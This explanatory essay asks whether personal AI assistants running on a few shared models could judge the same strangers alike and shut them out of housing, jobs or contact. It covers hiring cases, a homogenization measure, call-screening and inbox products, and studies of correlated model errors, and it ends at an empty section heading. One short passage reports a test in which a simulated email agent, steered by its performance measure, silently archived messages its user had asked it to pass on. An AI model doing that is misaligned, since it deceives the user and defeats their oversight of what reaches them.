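# Correlated judgments by shared AI assistants and the risk of systemic exclusion

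## The question and the ideas behind it

An AI assistant that reads its user's messages can also screen calls, look up strangers and shortlist tenants, dates or sellers. These tasks involve evaluating people who never chose to deal with the assistant. If most such assistants run on a few underlying models, their judgments of a given person may be correlated, meaning they agree more often than independent judgments with the same refusal rates would. Someone whom one model rates badly could then be refused by nearly everyone they approach. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, every decision-maker for a whole kind of opportunity, such as rented housing in a town, refuses the same person. This worry predates AI assistants and comes mostly from hiring.

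In 2012 Kyle Behm, then in his early twenties, applied online for hourly jobs at seven American companies: Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreen and Yum Brands. He had done similar work before and knew someone at the local Kroger, but all seven turned him down. Weber and Dwoskin (2014) report in the Wall Street Journal article *Are workplace personality tests fair?* that a Kroger employee told him he had scored "red" on the application's personality test, which supposedly meant that he might ignore customers when upset. The test asked applicants how far they agreed with about 80 statements, such as "You are always cheerful". Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about 18 months earlier, and thought it wrong to give false answers. His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination complaints against all seven companies with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,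 the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

Cathy O'Neil retold the story in her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction* to show that an odd hiring test is a local nuisance when one employer uses it, but can shut someone out of a labour market when many do. She described the firms as all using the same test, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) repeats that claim. The newspaper article by Weber and Dwoskin offers weaker evidence for it. They trace only Kroger's and PetSmart's tests to a common source, a vendor called Unicru, which leaves the other five refusals unexplained. They also report that employers could have the scoring customised.

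Coincidence is also hard to rule out. If seven employers each refuse 80% of their applicants and decide independently, about 21% of people who apply to all seven will be refused by all of them (0.8 to the seventh power). If each refuses only 30%, the figure drops to about one in 4,600. Without the companies' refusal rates, nobody can say how surprising Behm's run of refusals was. The baseline of independence is the share of people who would be refused everywhere by chance if decision-makers kept their refusal rates but decided independently. Anyone claiming that a shared system caused someone's exclusion must first show that more people are refused everywhere than this baseline predicts.

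Personal assistants could take the place of the personality test. A personal assistant here is an AI system that acts for one user and can read, rank, filter or answer messages, listings and profiles. The person it evaluates is the judged person, and whoever finally accepts or refuses that person is the decision-maker. Suppose a woman writes to forty landlords, each of whom lets an assistant rank the enquiries. None of them has bought a screening test or agreed on anything with the others, and each may believe that the assistant is applying the landlord's own preferences. If thirty of the assistants run on one model, and something in the way she writes makes that model rank her near the bottom, she will hear nothing from those thirty landlords and won't know why. The question is whether this could happen often enough to matter, and whether it would wrong her if it did.

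### One model behind many assistants

The assistants at issue run on language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. It produces a reply by repeatedly choosing a piece and adding it to the text. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. Training on a huge body of text produces a text predictor. The developer then turns the predictor into an assistant with set manners and preferences through post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Those preferences can affect how the assistant judges people, for example which messages it treats as suspicious and which as reliable-sounding.

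After training, a model's weights are a file of numbers. The developer copies that file onto as many machines as demand requires, and the same numbers process requests from millions of users. The requests differ mainly in their text, which includes the user's instructions, any notes the assistant has stored about the user, and the message or profile in question. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so even identical inputs can produce different answers. Still, if two landlords use assistants that share a model, the assistants' judgments are closer to those of one reader with two sets of notes than to those of two separate readers.

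Cost encourages this arrangement. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) discusses foundation models, which a developer trains once on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. These models take so many resources to build that their makers have to spread the cost over many uses. By November 2022, users had downloaded BERT, an early language model, 24 million times in a month, and hundreds of applications ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. A small company that sells an assistant has little reason to train a model from scratch when it can rent one.

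### Monoculture, homogenization and exclusion

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as a single algorithm guiding the choices of many separate decision-makers. Later work widened the definition to include similar algorithms, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses this wider version. The wider definition suits personal assistants better, since two assistants with the same weights and different instructions are not quite the same system. The opposite case, in which decision-makers use different algorithms, is called polyculture.

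Monoculture describes what decision-makers use. Outcome homogenization describes what happens to the people they judge: the degree to which the same people get the same result from every decision-maker. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues gives it a measure. Take the systemic rejection rate, which is the share of people whom every decision-maker refuses, and divide it by the baseline of independence, which is the decision-makers' refusal rates multiplied together:

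H = (share of people whom all refuse) ÷ (refusal rate 1 × refusal rate 2 × … × refusal rate k)

An H of 1 means that total refusals are as common as chance would make them, and a higher value means that they are more common. If three landlords each refuse 20% of enquirers independently, 0.8% of enquirers get three refusals. If all three follow one model's verdict, each landlord still refuses 20%, but they all refuse the same people, so 20% of enquirers get three refusals and H is 25.

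Dividing by the baseline matters because strict decision-makers would otherwise look homogeneous merely for being strict. It also lets an investigator measure shared outcomes separately from their cause. Hiring managers with no software can converge on the same candidates because their firms have the same needs or because they hold the same prejudices, and a common model does not guarantee common results. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of image classifiers to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph was wearing earrings or a necklace, some on top of a shared foundation model and some from scratch. They expected the shared model to concentrate the errors on the same faces, but the classifiers trained from scratch did so more. The researchers guessed that those classifiers, having seen only the celebrity photographs, had picked up the quirks of that collection. Classifying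 jewellery is very different from handling tenancy enquiries, but the result is reason enough to measure agreement between assistants instead of inferring it from their underlying model.

Homogenization counts as systemic exclusion only when the refusals cover a whole kind of opportunity. The term also carries a moral claim, since Creel and Hellman use it in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* when they argue that arbitrary exclusion becomes a moral concern if it bars a person from a broad range of opportunities.

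Ajunwa (2021), in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems*, coined the related term "algorithmic blackballing" for the use of stored profiles to reject applicants again. In Ajunwa's example, a company's hiring platform rejects a man called John and keeps his profile. When he applies for another job there, perhaps years later, the platform uses the old profile to reject him, regardless of what he has learned since. Ajunwa found no law to stop platforms from selling such profiles, so a second employer could reject him on the same basis. Here the common source is a record that many decision-makers consult. Hedden and Raghavan use the term for a shared algorithm instead, and Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, treat blackballing, systemic exclusion and outcome homogenization as names for one phenomenon, in which the same people repeatedly get bad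 outcomes.

The two mechanisms may well feel the same to the person who keeps losing, but their remedies differ. John needs the platform to delete or correct his file, while a correct file would not help someone whom a shared model marks down for an accurate description. The mechanisms can also work together. Pymetrics, the hiring vendor in the 2026 study, scored applicants on how they played a set of online games and reused the stored results for any further application within 330 days. If someone applied to another employer in that time, a Pymetrics model judged them on the same results.

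### How this differs from ordinary bias

Systemic exclusion can occur without bias in the usual sense, which is a difference between groups. An investigator looking for bias compares, for instance, the rates at which a system accepts Black and white applicants, and treats a large enough difference as evidence of discrimination. In the example of the three landlords, if the enquirers come from two groups of 1,000 people each and the shared model refuses 200 people in each group, both groups have a refusal rate of 20%, yet 400 people have no flat to view. If the landlords had decided independently at the same rates, only about 16 people would have been refused by all three. The 400 may have nothing in common that a law would recognise, only some habit of phrasing or a gap in their histories that the model weighs heavily.

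Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2022 using US Census survey data. They trained separate models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance, then checked whether the three models made errors on the same people. H stayed near 1 when measured by racial group, showing little sign of the pattern, but was consistently higher when measured by individual. These were prediction errors on a research dataset and nobody lost a job because of them, so the experiment establishes only that a group-level check can miss people whom several models all get wrong.

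The two problems often occur together. The 2026 hiring study found clear racial disparities in one vendor's recommendations, and it also found that more people were rejected from every position they applied for than would be expected by chance. Fixing the disparities would not necessarily fix the repeated rejections, because a vendor could equalise its acceptance rates across every legally protected group and still reject the same individuals each time.

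### The farming analogy

The term "monoculture" comes from agriculture. A farmer who plants a single crop variety does well in most years but can lose the whole harvest to a pathogen that would destroy only part of a mixed planting. Computer security researchers used the comparison for networks in which every machine has the same flaw. Legal scholars then applied it to credit. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who wrote that lenders' assessment methods had converged and then failed together when economic conditions changed.

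Shared algorithms can do harm under ordinary conditions, which the farming comparison obscures if taken literally. A blight is sudden, so the comparison implies that a shared system serves everyone better in normal times but carries the risk of a rare disaster. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that firms that all adopt a more accurate algorithm can end up with worse hires on average even without a disaster. Exclusion needs no shock either, because a model that ranks the same few people last excludes them every day, while it works well for nearly all its users and for most of the people it judges. This exclusion is harder to notice than a dead field, since a landlord whose assistant has put one enquiry at the bottom still sees a good shortlist.

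Hedden and Raghavan think the critics have overstated the dangers of monoculture, and they warn against settling the matter by "a quick analogy with agriculture". They are right about the analogy, at least, and the alternative is to examine the argument step by step.

### Four steps from shared model to unjust exclusion

The argument has four necessary steps. First, assistants must judge people in ways that affect what their users do; an assistant that only files messages by topic excludes nobody. Second, their verdicts on the same person must agree more than independent verdicts would, despite differences between models and between the users who instruct them. Third, this agreement must add up across decision-makers. A person looking for a home needs only one flat, so thirty matching refusals may do her little harm if ten other landlords read their messages themselves. Hedden and Raghavan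 also point out that where the number of places is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a place but not how many people do. Fourth, the people shut out must suffer harm without good reason. Bommasani and colleagues mention would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, whom every law firm justly turns away.

Behm's story fits some of these steps better than others. A test judged him, and he learned the result at Kroger. There is evidence of a common source for two of the seven employers. The refusals accumulated, at least across the seven companies he tried. As for whether there was good reason to refuse him, he told Weber and Dwoskin that his disorder had never caused a problem in earlier jobs and that his references would have confirmed it.

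Most of the direct evidence on the later steps concerns institutions like these employers, because their decisions are easier to track. A hiring vendor keeps every score in one database with an identifier for each applicant, so the 2026 study could follow the same person from one employer to the next. No one had done this before at scale with deployed hiring algorithms. A similar study of personal assistants would have to track one person through the private inboxes of many unconnected users, most of whom keep no record of whom their assistant ranked low. The case about personal assistants is therefore partly a projection. It combines observations of how language models judge people with evidence of what hiring systems, tenant screening and blacklists have done to those they refused, and it assumes that private users will rely on their assistants' judgments about as heavily as institutions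 have relied on their vendors' scores.

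## How a personal assistant comes to judge other people

People seldom ask an assistant for its opinion of a stranger, but it has to judge the people involved when it clears an inbox, answers a call or looks for a garage that can take the car on Friday. The assistant may never state its judgment, which may show only in a message it places near the bottom of a list or a call it doesn't put through.

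### What the assistant has to go on

The assistant works mostly from text, such as emails, automatic call transcripts, and profiles and search results, which sometimes include pictures. The product also gives the model whatever else it can access, such as the user's address book, earlier messages, calendar and standing instructions. The person being judged controls only their own words and usually doesn't know what else the model reads.

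The model has to infer from this material whether the sender is selling something, whether they are who they claim to be, and whether it would matter if the user never replied. It doesn't need a separate trust score to do this. Suppose the model is instructed to label each message "urgent", "normal" or "ignore". It computes how likely each label is to come next, given all the text in its input, so both the request and an awkward opening line can shift those likelihoods. If the user asks why a message was labeled "ignore", the model will give a reason, but it writes that reason after choosing the label and may leave out what decided the choice.

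Strangers start at a disadvantage when an assistant sorts email. Google's AI Inbox, a view of Gmail that picks out what matters most, uses frequent contacts, saved contacts and relationships inferred from the messages themselves, according to TechRepublic's *Gmail Enters the Gemini Era With AI-Powered Inbox Overhaul*. Someone writing for the first time has none of these, so the assistant has to rely on the wording. Wording seems to carry most of the information even when the sender is known. *Measure Before You Train* (2026) compares several ways of sorting one person's multilingual inbox. One method, which used word statistics and no language model, identified the type of message correctly 74% of the time with the sender's name and 70% without it. Hiding the sender made no difference to how well it rated urgency. With names available, it was 89% accurate at recognising noise. Results from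 one inbox may not hold for assistants in general, but they suggest that a stranger's phrasing matters a good deal.

### From summary to refusal

The assistant's judgment of a person can take four forms, each giving the user a different chance of catching a mistake. A summary shortens what someone wrote, a ranking puts people in order, and a filter moves some of them out of the user's ordinary view. A refusal ends the contact, for instance by hanging up, declining in the user's name or deleting the message.

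| Output | What the user sees | What it takes to correct the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A line or two, with the original underneath | Opening the original |
| Ranking | Everyone, in the assistant's order | Reading the people at the bottom as carefully as those at the top |
| Filter | A shorter list, with the rest in a folder or log | Suspecting a mistake and going to look for it |
| Refusal | Nothing, or a note that the assistant has dealt with it | Finding out in time, then making contact again |

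People may not take these opportunities to correct a verdict. A summary that leaves out the one detail the user would have cared about gives them no reason to open the original. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) reserve the word "delegation" for cases where someone adopts an AI system's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By that definition, a landlord who reads only the top five of forty ranked enquiries has delegated thirty-five refusals, even though every message is still there to read. They warn that human review can become a rubber stamp when there is a lot to get through, which is when people want an assistant. They also say there is not yet enough evidence to tell how common delegation is, because most studies record what people intend or report and few observe what they do.

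A filter may also follow priorities other than its user's. In one test in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a simulated email agent had instructions from its user to pass on certain kinds of message, but the agent's performance measure counted messages on one topic against it. The agent archived messages on that topic that it should have passed on. The test was artificial, but a user in that position could not have told from the inbox that messages were missing.

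### What phones, inboxes and agents do now

Call screening is the most familiar case. By October 2026, iPhones, Google Pixels and Samsung Galaxy phones all offered it (Knutsson, 2026, *Make unknown callers explain why they're calling*). Samsung's version comes with its One UI 8.5 software (Sholtz, 2026, *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works*). According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, an iPhone with the feature switched on asks an unknown caller for a name and a reason for calling. The user watches a live transcript of the answer and can pick up, ignore the call or send a reply for Siri, Apple's assistant, to read aloud. This is close to a summary, since the software collects the caller's words and leaves the judging to the user.

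Google's version can even refuse calls. Google's article *7 ways Pixel Call Assist helps you manage and screen calls* (McHugh-Johnson, 2025) describes an automatic mode in which the phone answers suspicious-looking calls itself and asks who is calling and why. If it classifies a call as probably spam, it hangs up. Otherwise it rings and shows a summary of what the caller said. The user can follow the transcript live or check the recording later, after the caller has gone. Screening is manual by default, so users have to turn on the automatic mode.

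Even the milder kind of call screening puts a burden on honest callers. iPhone users have had mixed results with delivery and service calls, according to SA Observer's *Apple Is Bringing the “Phone” Back to iPhone*. Australian Apple News' *Stop scam calls on your iPhone without missing important unknown callers* (2026) explains how to set up the screening so that doctors, couriers, tradespeople and schools can still get through. These callers will probably try again because they have a job to do, but someone with a less obvious reason to call may not.

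In email, Google has gone further with summaries than with ranking. It announced AI Inbox in January 2026, when Gmail had more than 3 billion users, but at first only "trusted testers" could use it (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*). In May, Google began extending it to US subscribers on its cheaper AI plans. It reached US users of Workspace, Google's suite for organisations, in October (Mehta, 2026, *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*). AI Inbox sits beside the ordinary inbox and does not replace it (9to5Google, 2026), so users can still find any message it leaves out in the ordinary inbox.

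Summaries have spread faster, partly because people don't have to ask for them. On November 10 Google (2026) announced that it was extending summaries of long email threads and a drafting tool, both built on its Gemini models, to more Workspace users. According to the notice, quoted in *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team* (Alamo, 2026), both features would be "ON by default" for all Workspace users aged 18 and over, though anyone could turn them off. Most threads long enough to need a summary involve people the user already knows, so these summaries threaten strangers less than a ranking would.

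Apple has added fewer features of this kind. In its September 2026 release notes for iOS 27, reproduced in iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026), Apple promises suggestions in Mail for acting on an email and a more capable Siri that understands the user's personal context. It lists no new filter for callers or senders.

Agents that look for people or services judge differently, by choosing whom to contact. On November 17, Google made Tasks, a mode in which Gemini carries out errands, free in six countries, with some new features starting in the US (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Tasks began in May as Gemini Spark, a feature for paying subscribers, and can now telephone businesses, make appointments and buy things (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). Woodward, who runs Google Labs, gave the example of booking a car service at one of the two nearest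 dealerships. According to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026), the agent found both on Google Maps, called them at the same time, said that it was an AI, and booked a slot within five minutes. The third-nearest dealership was not contacted and never learned about the request. The user had set distance as the criterion, but if he had asked for "someone reliable", the model would have had to decide what counted as reliable.

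Dating and housing are at an earlier stage. In September 2025, Meta announced an assistant for Facebook Dating that looks for matches to a description the user types, so the model's reading of a profile helps determine who gets seen. In a 2024 interview, Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, imagined a future in which assistants date each other and tell their owners whom to meet. In housing, OpenAI brought the property site Zillow into ChatGPT in October 2025 so that people could search its listings from the chatbot. This helps people look for homes but doesn't change how landlords choose tenants. However, a landlord can already screen tenants with an ordinary chatbot by pasting in forty enquiries and asking for the best five. This takes less than a minute and won't appear in any product announcement.

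### Few suppliers, several models

A handful of companies supply most of these assistants. In 2025 Meta reported a billion monthly users for Meta AI, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Newsroom America reports that Tasks in Gemini is rolling out to hundreds of millions of people. These figures can't be used to calculate market shares, because they cover different periods, many people use more than one assistant, and some uses, such as asking for a recipe, don't exclude anyone. Gmail's 3 billion users are only an upper limit on how many people use its AI features.

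Assistants sold under different brands may also share underlying models. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models and later added Anthropic's as an option. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base the next generation of its own models on Gemini. Someone who calls one person's iPhone and another person's Pixel may therefore be dealing with related models from one developer, if both phones use those models to handle the call.

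One supplier can run several models. When Google announced AI Inbox, Gemini 3 powered many of Gmail's new features. Tasks launched on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, and Pixel's call notes use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone. A list of companies therefore gives only a rough idea of how many separate models judge a stranger. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list provider concentration as one of several conditions for people's decisions to converge, along with similar model outputs and users who follow them closely.

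### What makes a model trust someone

How a model judges people is rarely visible in a product, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers vary the person and hold everything else fixed. The most direct is Lerman and Dover's *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A* in 2026. They ran 43,200 simulated decisions across five models and five scenarios, and compared the models with about a thousand human participants. The scenarios included deciding how much to lend a small-business owner, deciding whether to trust a babysitter, rating a boss and choosing a donation for the founder of a charity.

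Lerman and Dover took their account of trust from psychology, which commonly divides trustworthiness into competence (can this person do it?), benevolence (do they mean well?) and integrity (do they keep to honest principles?). They varied these qualities, along with age, religion and gender, in the description of the person and measured how the decision changed. If a model lends more to an honest borrower than to an otherwise identical dishonest one, integrity is affecting its trust. Here "trust" refers only to this pattern in the model's answers, not to anything the model may feel.

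Competence, integrity and kindness strongly predicted the models' decisions in most cases, as they did people's. But human participants tended to form one overall impression, while the models treated the three qualities more like separate columns in a spreadsheet, as Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026) puts it. The models' approach has some merit, because a model that rates people higher for honesty and lower for incompetence is at least responding to things that a lender or a parent would want to know.

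The models also judged people differently by age, religion and gender when their descriptions were otherwise identical, which is harder to defend. Older people often did better than younger ones, though sometimes they did worse. Religion mattered most when money was involved, and gender mattered in certain models and scenarios. Hebrew University calls the differences in the financial scenarios "consistent and sometimes sizable", and Dover says the models' biases can be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger. But some of the five models rewarded a trait that others penalised, which affects whether different assistants would shut out the same person.

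A small bias in a landlord's assistant can nearly halve a tenant's chance of a viewing if the assistant ranks enquirers and the landlord reads only the top few. If the assistant instead accepted everyone above a low bar, marking a tenant down slightly could have no effect. Suppose it ranks forty enquirers and the landlord reads the top five, so that each has a one-in-eight chance if nothing favours or harms them. If the scores follow a bell curve and the assistant marks one person down by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest amount by the usual conventions of social science, that person's chance falls to about one in fourteen.

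AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) found this difference by accident in *Need or Reputation?*. They asked five models to play a professor answering emails from people who wanted a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV. In a pilot, each model received one request at a time, and all five approved every request, whatever country it came from. This left no refusals to compare, so the researchers changed the task so that the professor could help only one of two people. They ran the new version on 2,560 pairings of a country in the Global North with one in the Global South.

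When forced to choose between requesters, the three large models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, favoured those from the Global South, mainly from poorer countries. Two small models with freely downloadable weights favoured the Global North regardless of income. In a separate comparison by academic rank, most models put PhD candidates first, although the small models' choices also depended on the order of the options. The forced choice probably exaggerates these preferences, because the prompts gave the models little to go on besides country and rank. Human professors are not a neutral standard either. In the field experiment with real emails on which AlDahoul and colleagues based their simulation, signals of race affected who received a paywalled article. Still, the pilot shows that a test could easily miss the problem, because an assistant that would never turn down a lone stranger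 may consistently put the same sort of stranger last when it has to choose.

Neither experiment used a working personal assistant. Lerman and Dover told the models what a person was like, whereas an assistant has to guess from a few lines of text while also considering its user's instructions and history. The experiments showed that models can have consistent leanings about people, but did not measure how often those leanings determine what happens to a real message.

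### A stranger asks for a meeting

In a hypothetical case, a retired printer called Terry writes a truthful email to Anne, whom he has never met. It begins "You don't know me" and says that he worked with her father in the eighties, has some of her father's things that she ought to have, and would like to meet next week. He adds that he would rather not explain by email.

Anne's assistant receives the message along with Terry's address, a free webmail account two days old. Terry isn't in her contacts, and she has never written to him. She has told the assistant to always get rid of sales pitches and scams. The model has to infer what Terry wants, and his letter resembles a common kind of fraud: an unknown sender, a dead parent, something of value, and a reluctance to give details. A careful human secretary might be suspicious too, though one who had known Terry's father could ask Anne about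 the name.

If the assistant only summarises Terry's letter, Anne might see "Unknown sender wants to meet about your father's belongings" and open it. She might instead see "Unknown sender requests meeting, possible scam", and then whether she opens it depends on her curiosity. If the assistant ranks her messages, the letter will probably land at the bottom, though she might still reach it on a quiet day. Brookings' *Should consumers and businesses use AI assistants?* (2025) includes an example of what assistants do well, which is ranking scheduling requests by the user's relationship with the sender, and Terry has no relationship with Anne.

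Suppose, though, that Anne has let the assistant throw away unwanted mail, another convenience that Brookings mentions. This goes beyond AI Inbox, which would have left the letter in her ordinary inbox. The assistant moves Terry's letter to the trash and reports that it has cleared 41 messages. Anne has 30 days to recover the letter before Gmail deletes it, but she has no reason to look. Terry gets no bounce message or refusal, so he assumes that she has read the letter and doesn't want to hear from him.

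Anne is reasonable not to check the messages her assistant discards. Suppose 1,000 strangers write to her over a few years, and she would have wanted to read 100 of them. If the assistant discards 95% of the unwanted messages and only 10% of the wanted ones, that comes to 855 unwanted messages and 10 wanted ones. She would have to read about 87 discarded messages to find one she wanted. Two-thirds of the strangers' messages that reach her are now worth reading, up from one-tenth, so she has more reason to trust the assistant every day she uses it. Terry could probably have got through by naming the print works and describing the photographs, but nobody will tell him that.

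## Why different assistants reach the same verdict

If Terry also writes to Anne's brother, whose assistant comes from a different company, that assistant may well throw the letter away too. The two products could run on the same model. If they run on different models, the developers probably trained both on much of the same text and then used similar methods to turn them into assistants. The letter would also look suspicious to many human readers, so two assistants could both reject it even if they had nothing in common.

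### One file on many machines

Two assistants with the same weights are the simplest case. When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that tens of thousands of identical servers were still loading the same unaltered file.

Any flaw in the file is therefore on every server. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, gives several reasons why the model should be slow to act on its own judgment. One is that it operates at scale, so its errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations". The example given is a model that finds evidence of a massive fraud in the middle of a task. Misjudging a letter is a much smaller mistake, but the same file can repeat it in thousands of inboxes.

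Randomness in word choice could still make copies of a model disagree, but it seems to matter little when they judge what someone is like. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate the likability of 12 fictional people three times each, with the randomness left on. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the people rated rather than between runs. A value of 1 means that the runs match exactly. The average model scored .965, and 28 of the 34 scored at least .95. Real assistants also work from different users' instructions and histories, which may make their verdicts differ even when their weights are identical.

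Models with different names can also behave almost identically. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models in pairs, using the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta had built one from the other. More surprisingly, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about a fifth of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct link between the two, but it would be a mistake to count them as independent judges.

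### How far different models agree about people

Models from different developers also agree about people, at least when the people are easy to tell apart. Mahmud and colleagues tested 34 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Amazon. The models judged 12 profiles of invented undergraduates with different mixtures of ten traits, such as warmth, entitlement and ways of handling conflict. The researchers designed four of the students to be attractive company, four to be mixed and four to be unattractive. Each model scored each student from 1 to 7 on five statements about social attraction, or roughly how pleasant someone would be as a friend.

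The study reports two measures of agreement, both of which use only the order in which a model places the students. For Kendall's W, take each model's ranking from 1 to 12 and add up the ranks that each student receives. If the models agree, the totals lie far apart, from 34 for a student whom all 34 models put first to 408 for one whom they all put last. If the rankings are unrelated, every total lies near 221. W compares the actual spread with the largest possible one:

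W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models, n is the number of students, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their average. W ranges from 0 to 1, and it was .948.

The other measure, Spearman's rank correlation, compares two rankings at a time. It averaged .951 over all pairs of models. For comparison, if the first and second people in a ranking of 12 trade places, as do the third and fourth, and so on, the new ranking has a correlation of .958 with the old one. With this many models, W and the average rank correlation are always close, so they amount to one finding.

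That is very high agreement, but the study's design made much of it easy to reach. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the raters, drafted the profiles to the researchers' specifications, and the researchers revised them by hand to keep the characters distinct. Two models that agreed only on the three tiers, and ordered the four students within each tier at random, would still have an average correlation of about .90. If all the models sorted the students into the same three tiers, an overall correlation of .951 implies a correlation of only about .5 within the tiers. A landlord's forty enquirers are likely to be more like the students in one tier than like the full set of twelve, since most of them will be reasonably polite adults who want a flat. The lower figure may therefore be the better guide to how far assistants would agree about them.

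People seem to agree less than models do. Mahmud and colleagues asked 198 people to rate six of the characters, rewritten as employees of an AI start-up. About half the raters saw a version with the characters' names and pronouns switched to the other gender. Agreement was moderate in both groups, with single-rater intraclass correlations of .557 and .532.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' .95 because they measure different things. This version of the intraclass correlation falls when one rater is harsher than another, whereas W and Spearman's measure are unaffected because they use only the order of the ratings. The models did differ in harshness, with average scores from 3.87 to 5.09. The people also rated half as many profiles, and each gave a single rating, while each model's score was an average of three. Models may well agree with one another more than people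 do, but these numbers can't show by how much.

The researchers compared people more directly with 14 models on the same six employees. The average human and model scores had a correlation of about .98, although six profiles are too few to estimate it precisely. Switching the gender did not significantly change either average. But the models gave more extreme ratings, scoring the attractive characters about half a point higher than people did and the unattractive ones about half a point lower. That alone wouldn't change anyone's place in a ranking, but fewer of the characters near the bottom would pass a fixed cut-off.

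The models' average ranking also differed from the human one by placing a character called Priya above one called Theo. Theo was short on emotional warmth and not always available, and the models may have given this more weight than people did, which might matter to a reserved person.

### Training on the same text

The models in that experiment had mostly different weights, so their agreement must have other causes. One may be their training data. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona point out in *Monocultural Biases* (2026) that most leading models are trained partly on the same major public sources, such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If letters like Terry's appear in that archive mainly as examples of fraud, every model trained on it may learn to associate them with fraud.

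In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues named the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that when decision-makers' systems share components, such as training data or an underlying model, they will all fail the same people more often. Their evidence for it was mixed, and stronger for shared data than for shared models.

One of their tests of shared data used records of 1,000 German credit contracts. They trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether the amount was above 2,000. In one version, both models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same records. Models that learned from the same people were more likely to make mistakes on the same people. Checking only each model's accuracy would not have revealed this, because the error rates were almost identical in the two versions.

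The pattern generally held across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. It weakened as the samples grew, because models learn much the same things from two large samples of one source. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, so two developers could train on entirely different documents and still end up with similar models if both drew on the web.

The results for shared models were less clear. Sharing a model did not concentrate the errors in the jewellery experiment. Among classifiers that did share a model, however, those that kept its weights fixed and trained only a small final layer had more failures in common than those that retrained all the weights for the new task. This was true both for photographs and for a set of text-classification tasks, where the researchers could compare only men and women as groups. An intermediate method, which changed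 less than 0.1% of the shared weights, gave much the same result on text as retraining everything. The number of weights two systems share is therefore a poor measure of how alike their verdicts will be. Still, a company that rents a model and adds only its own instructions changes none of the weights, so its approach is closest to training only a final layer, the method that produced the most shared failures.

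Kim and colleagues tested the hypothesis on modern language models at a much larger scale. They compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. They also compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices.

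Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance without having a common source, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Stronger evidence is that some pairs of models matched much more often than others on the same questions. Models from the same company shared errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, where the models' designs are public, a shared basic architecture added about 8 points, and models of similar size also matched more often.

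When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. The researchers estimate that, on Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. Developers have since replaced the models in this study with better ones. If the trend has continued, current models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

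Kim and colleagues also simulated what this would do to job applicants. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés against real job descriptions, and assumed that each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 0.3% of applicants got no interview when 20 firms chose at random and independently, compared with about 20% when the firms used a variety of models. If every firm had used the same model, they would all have picked the same quarter and left out the other 75%. A market in which firms used the newest models from five different companies did only slightly worse than one in which they picked models at random. Having several suppliers therefore left far fewer people without an interview than having one, but far more than independent decisions would have.

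### What post-training adds

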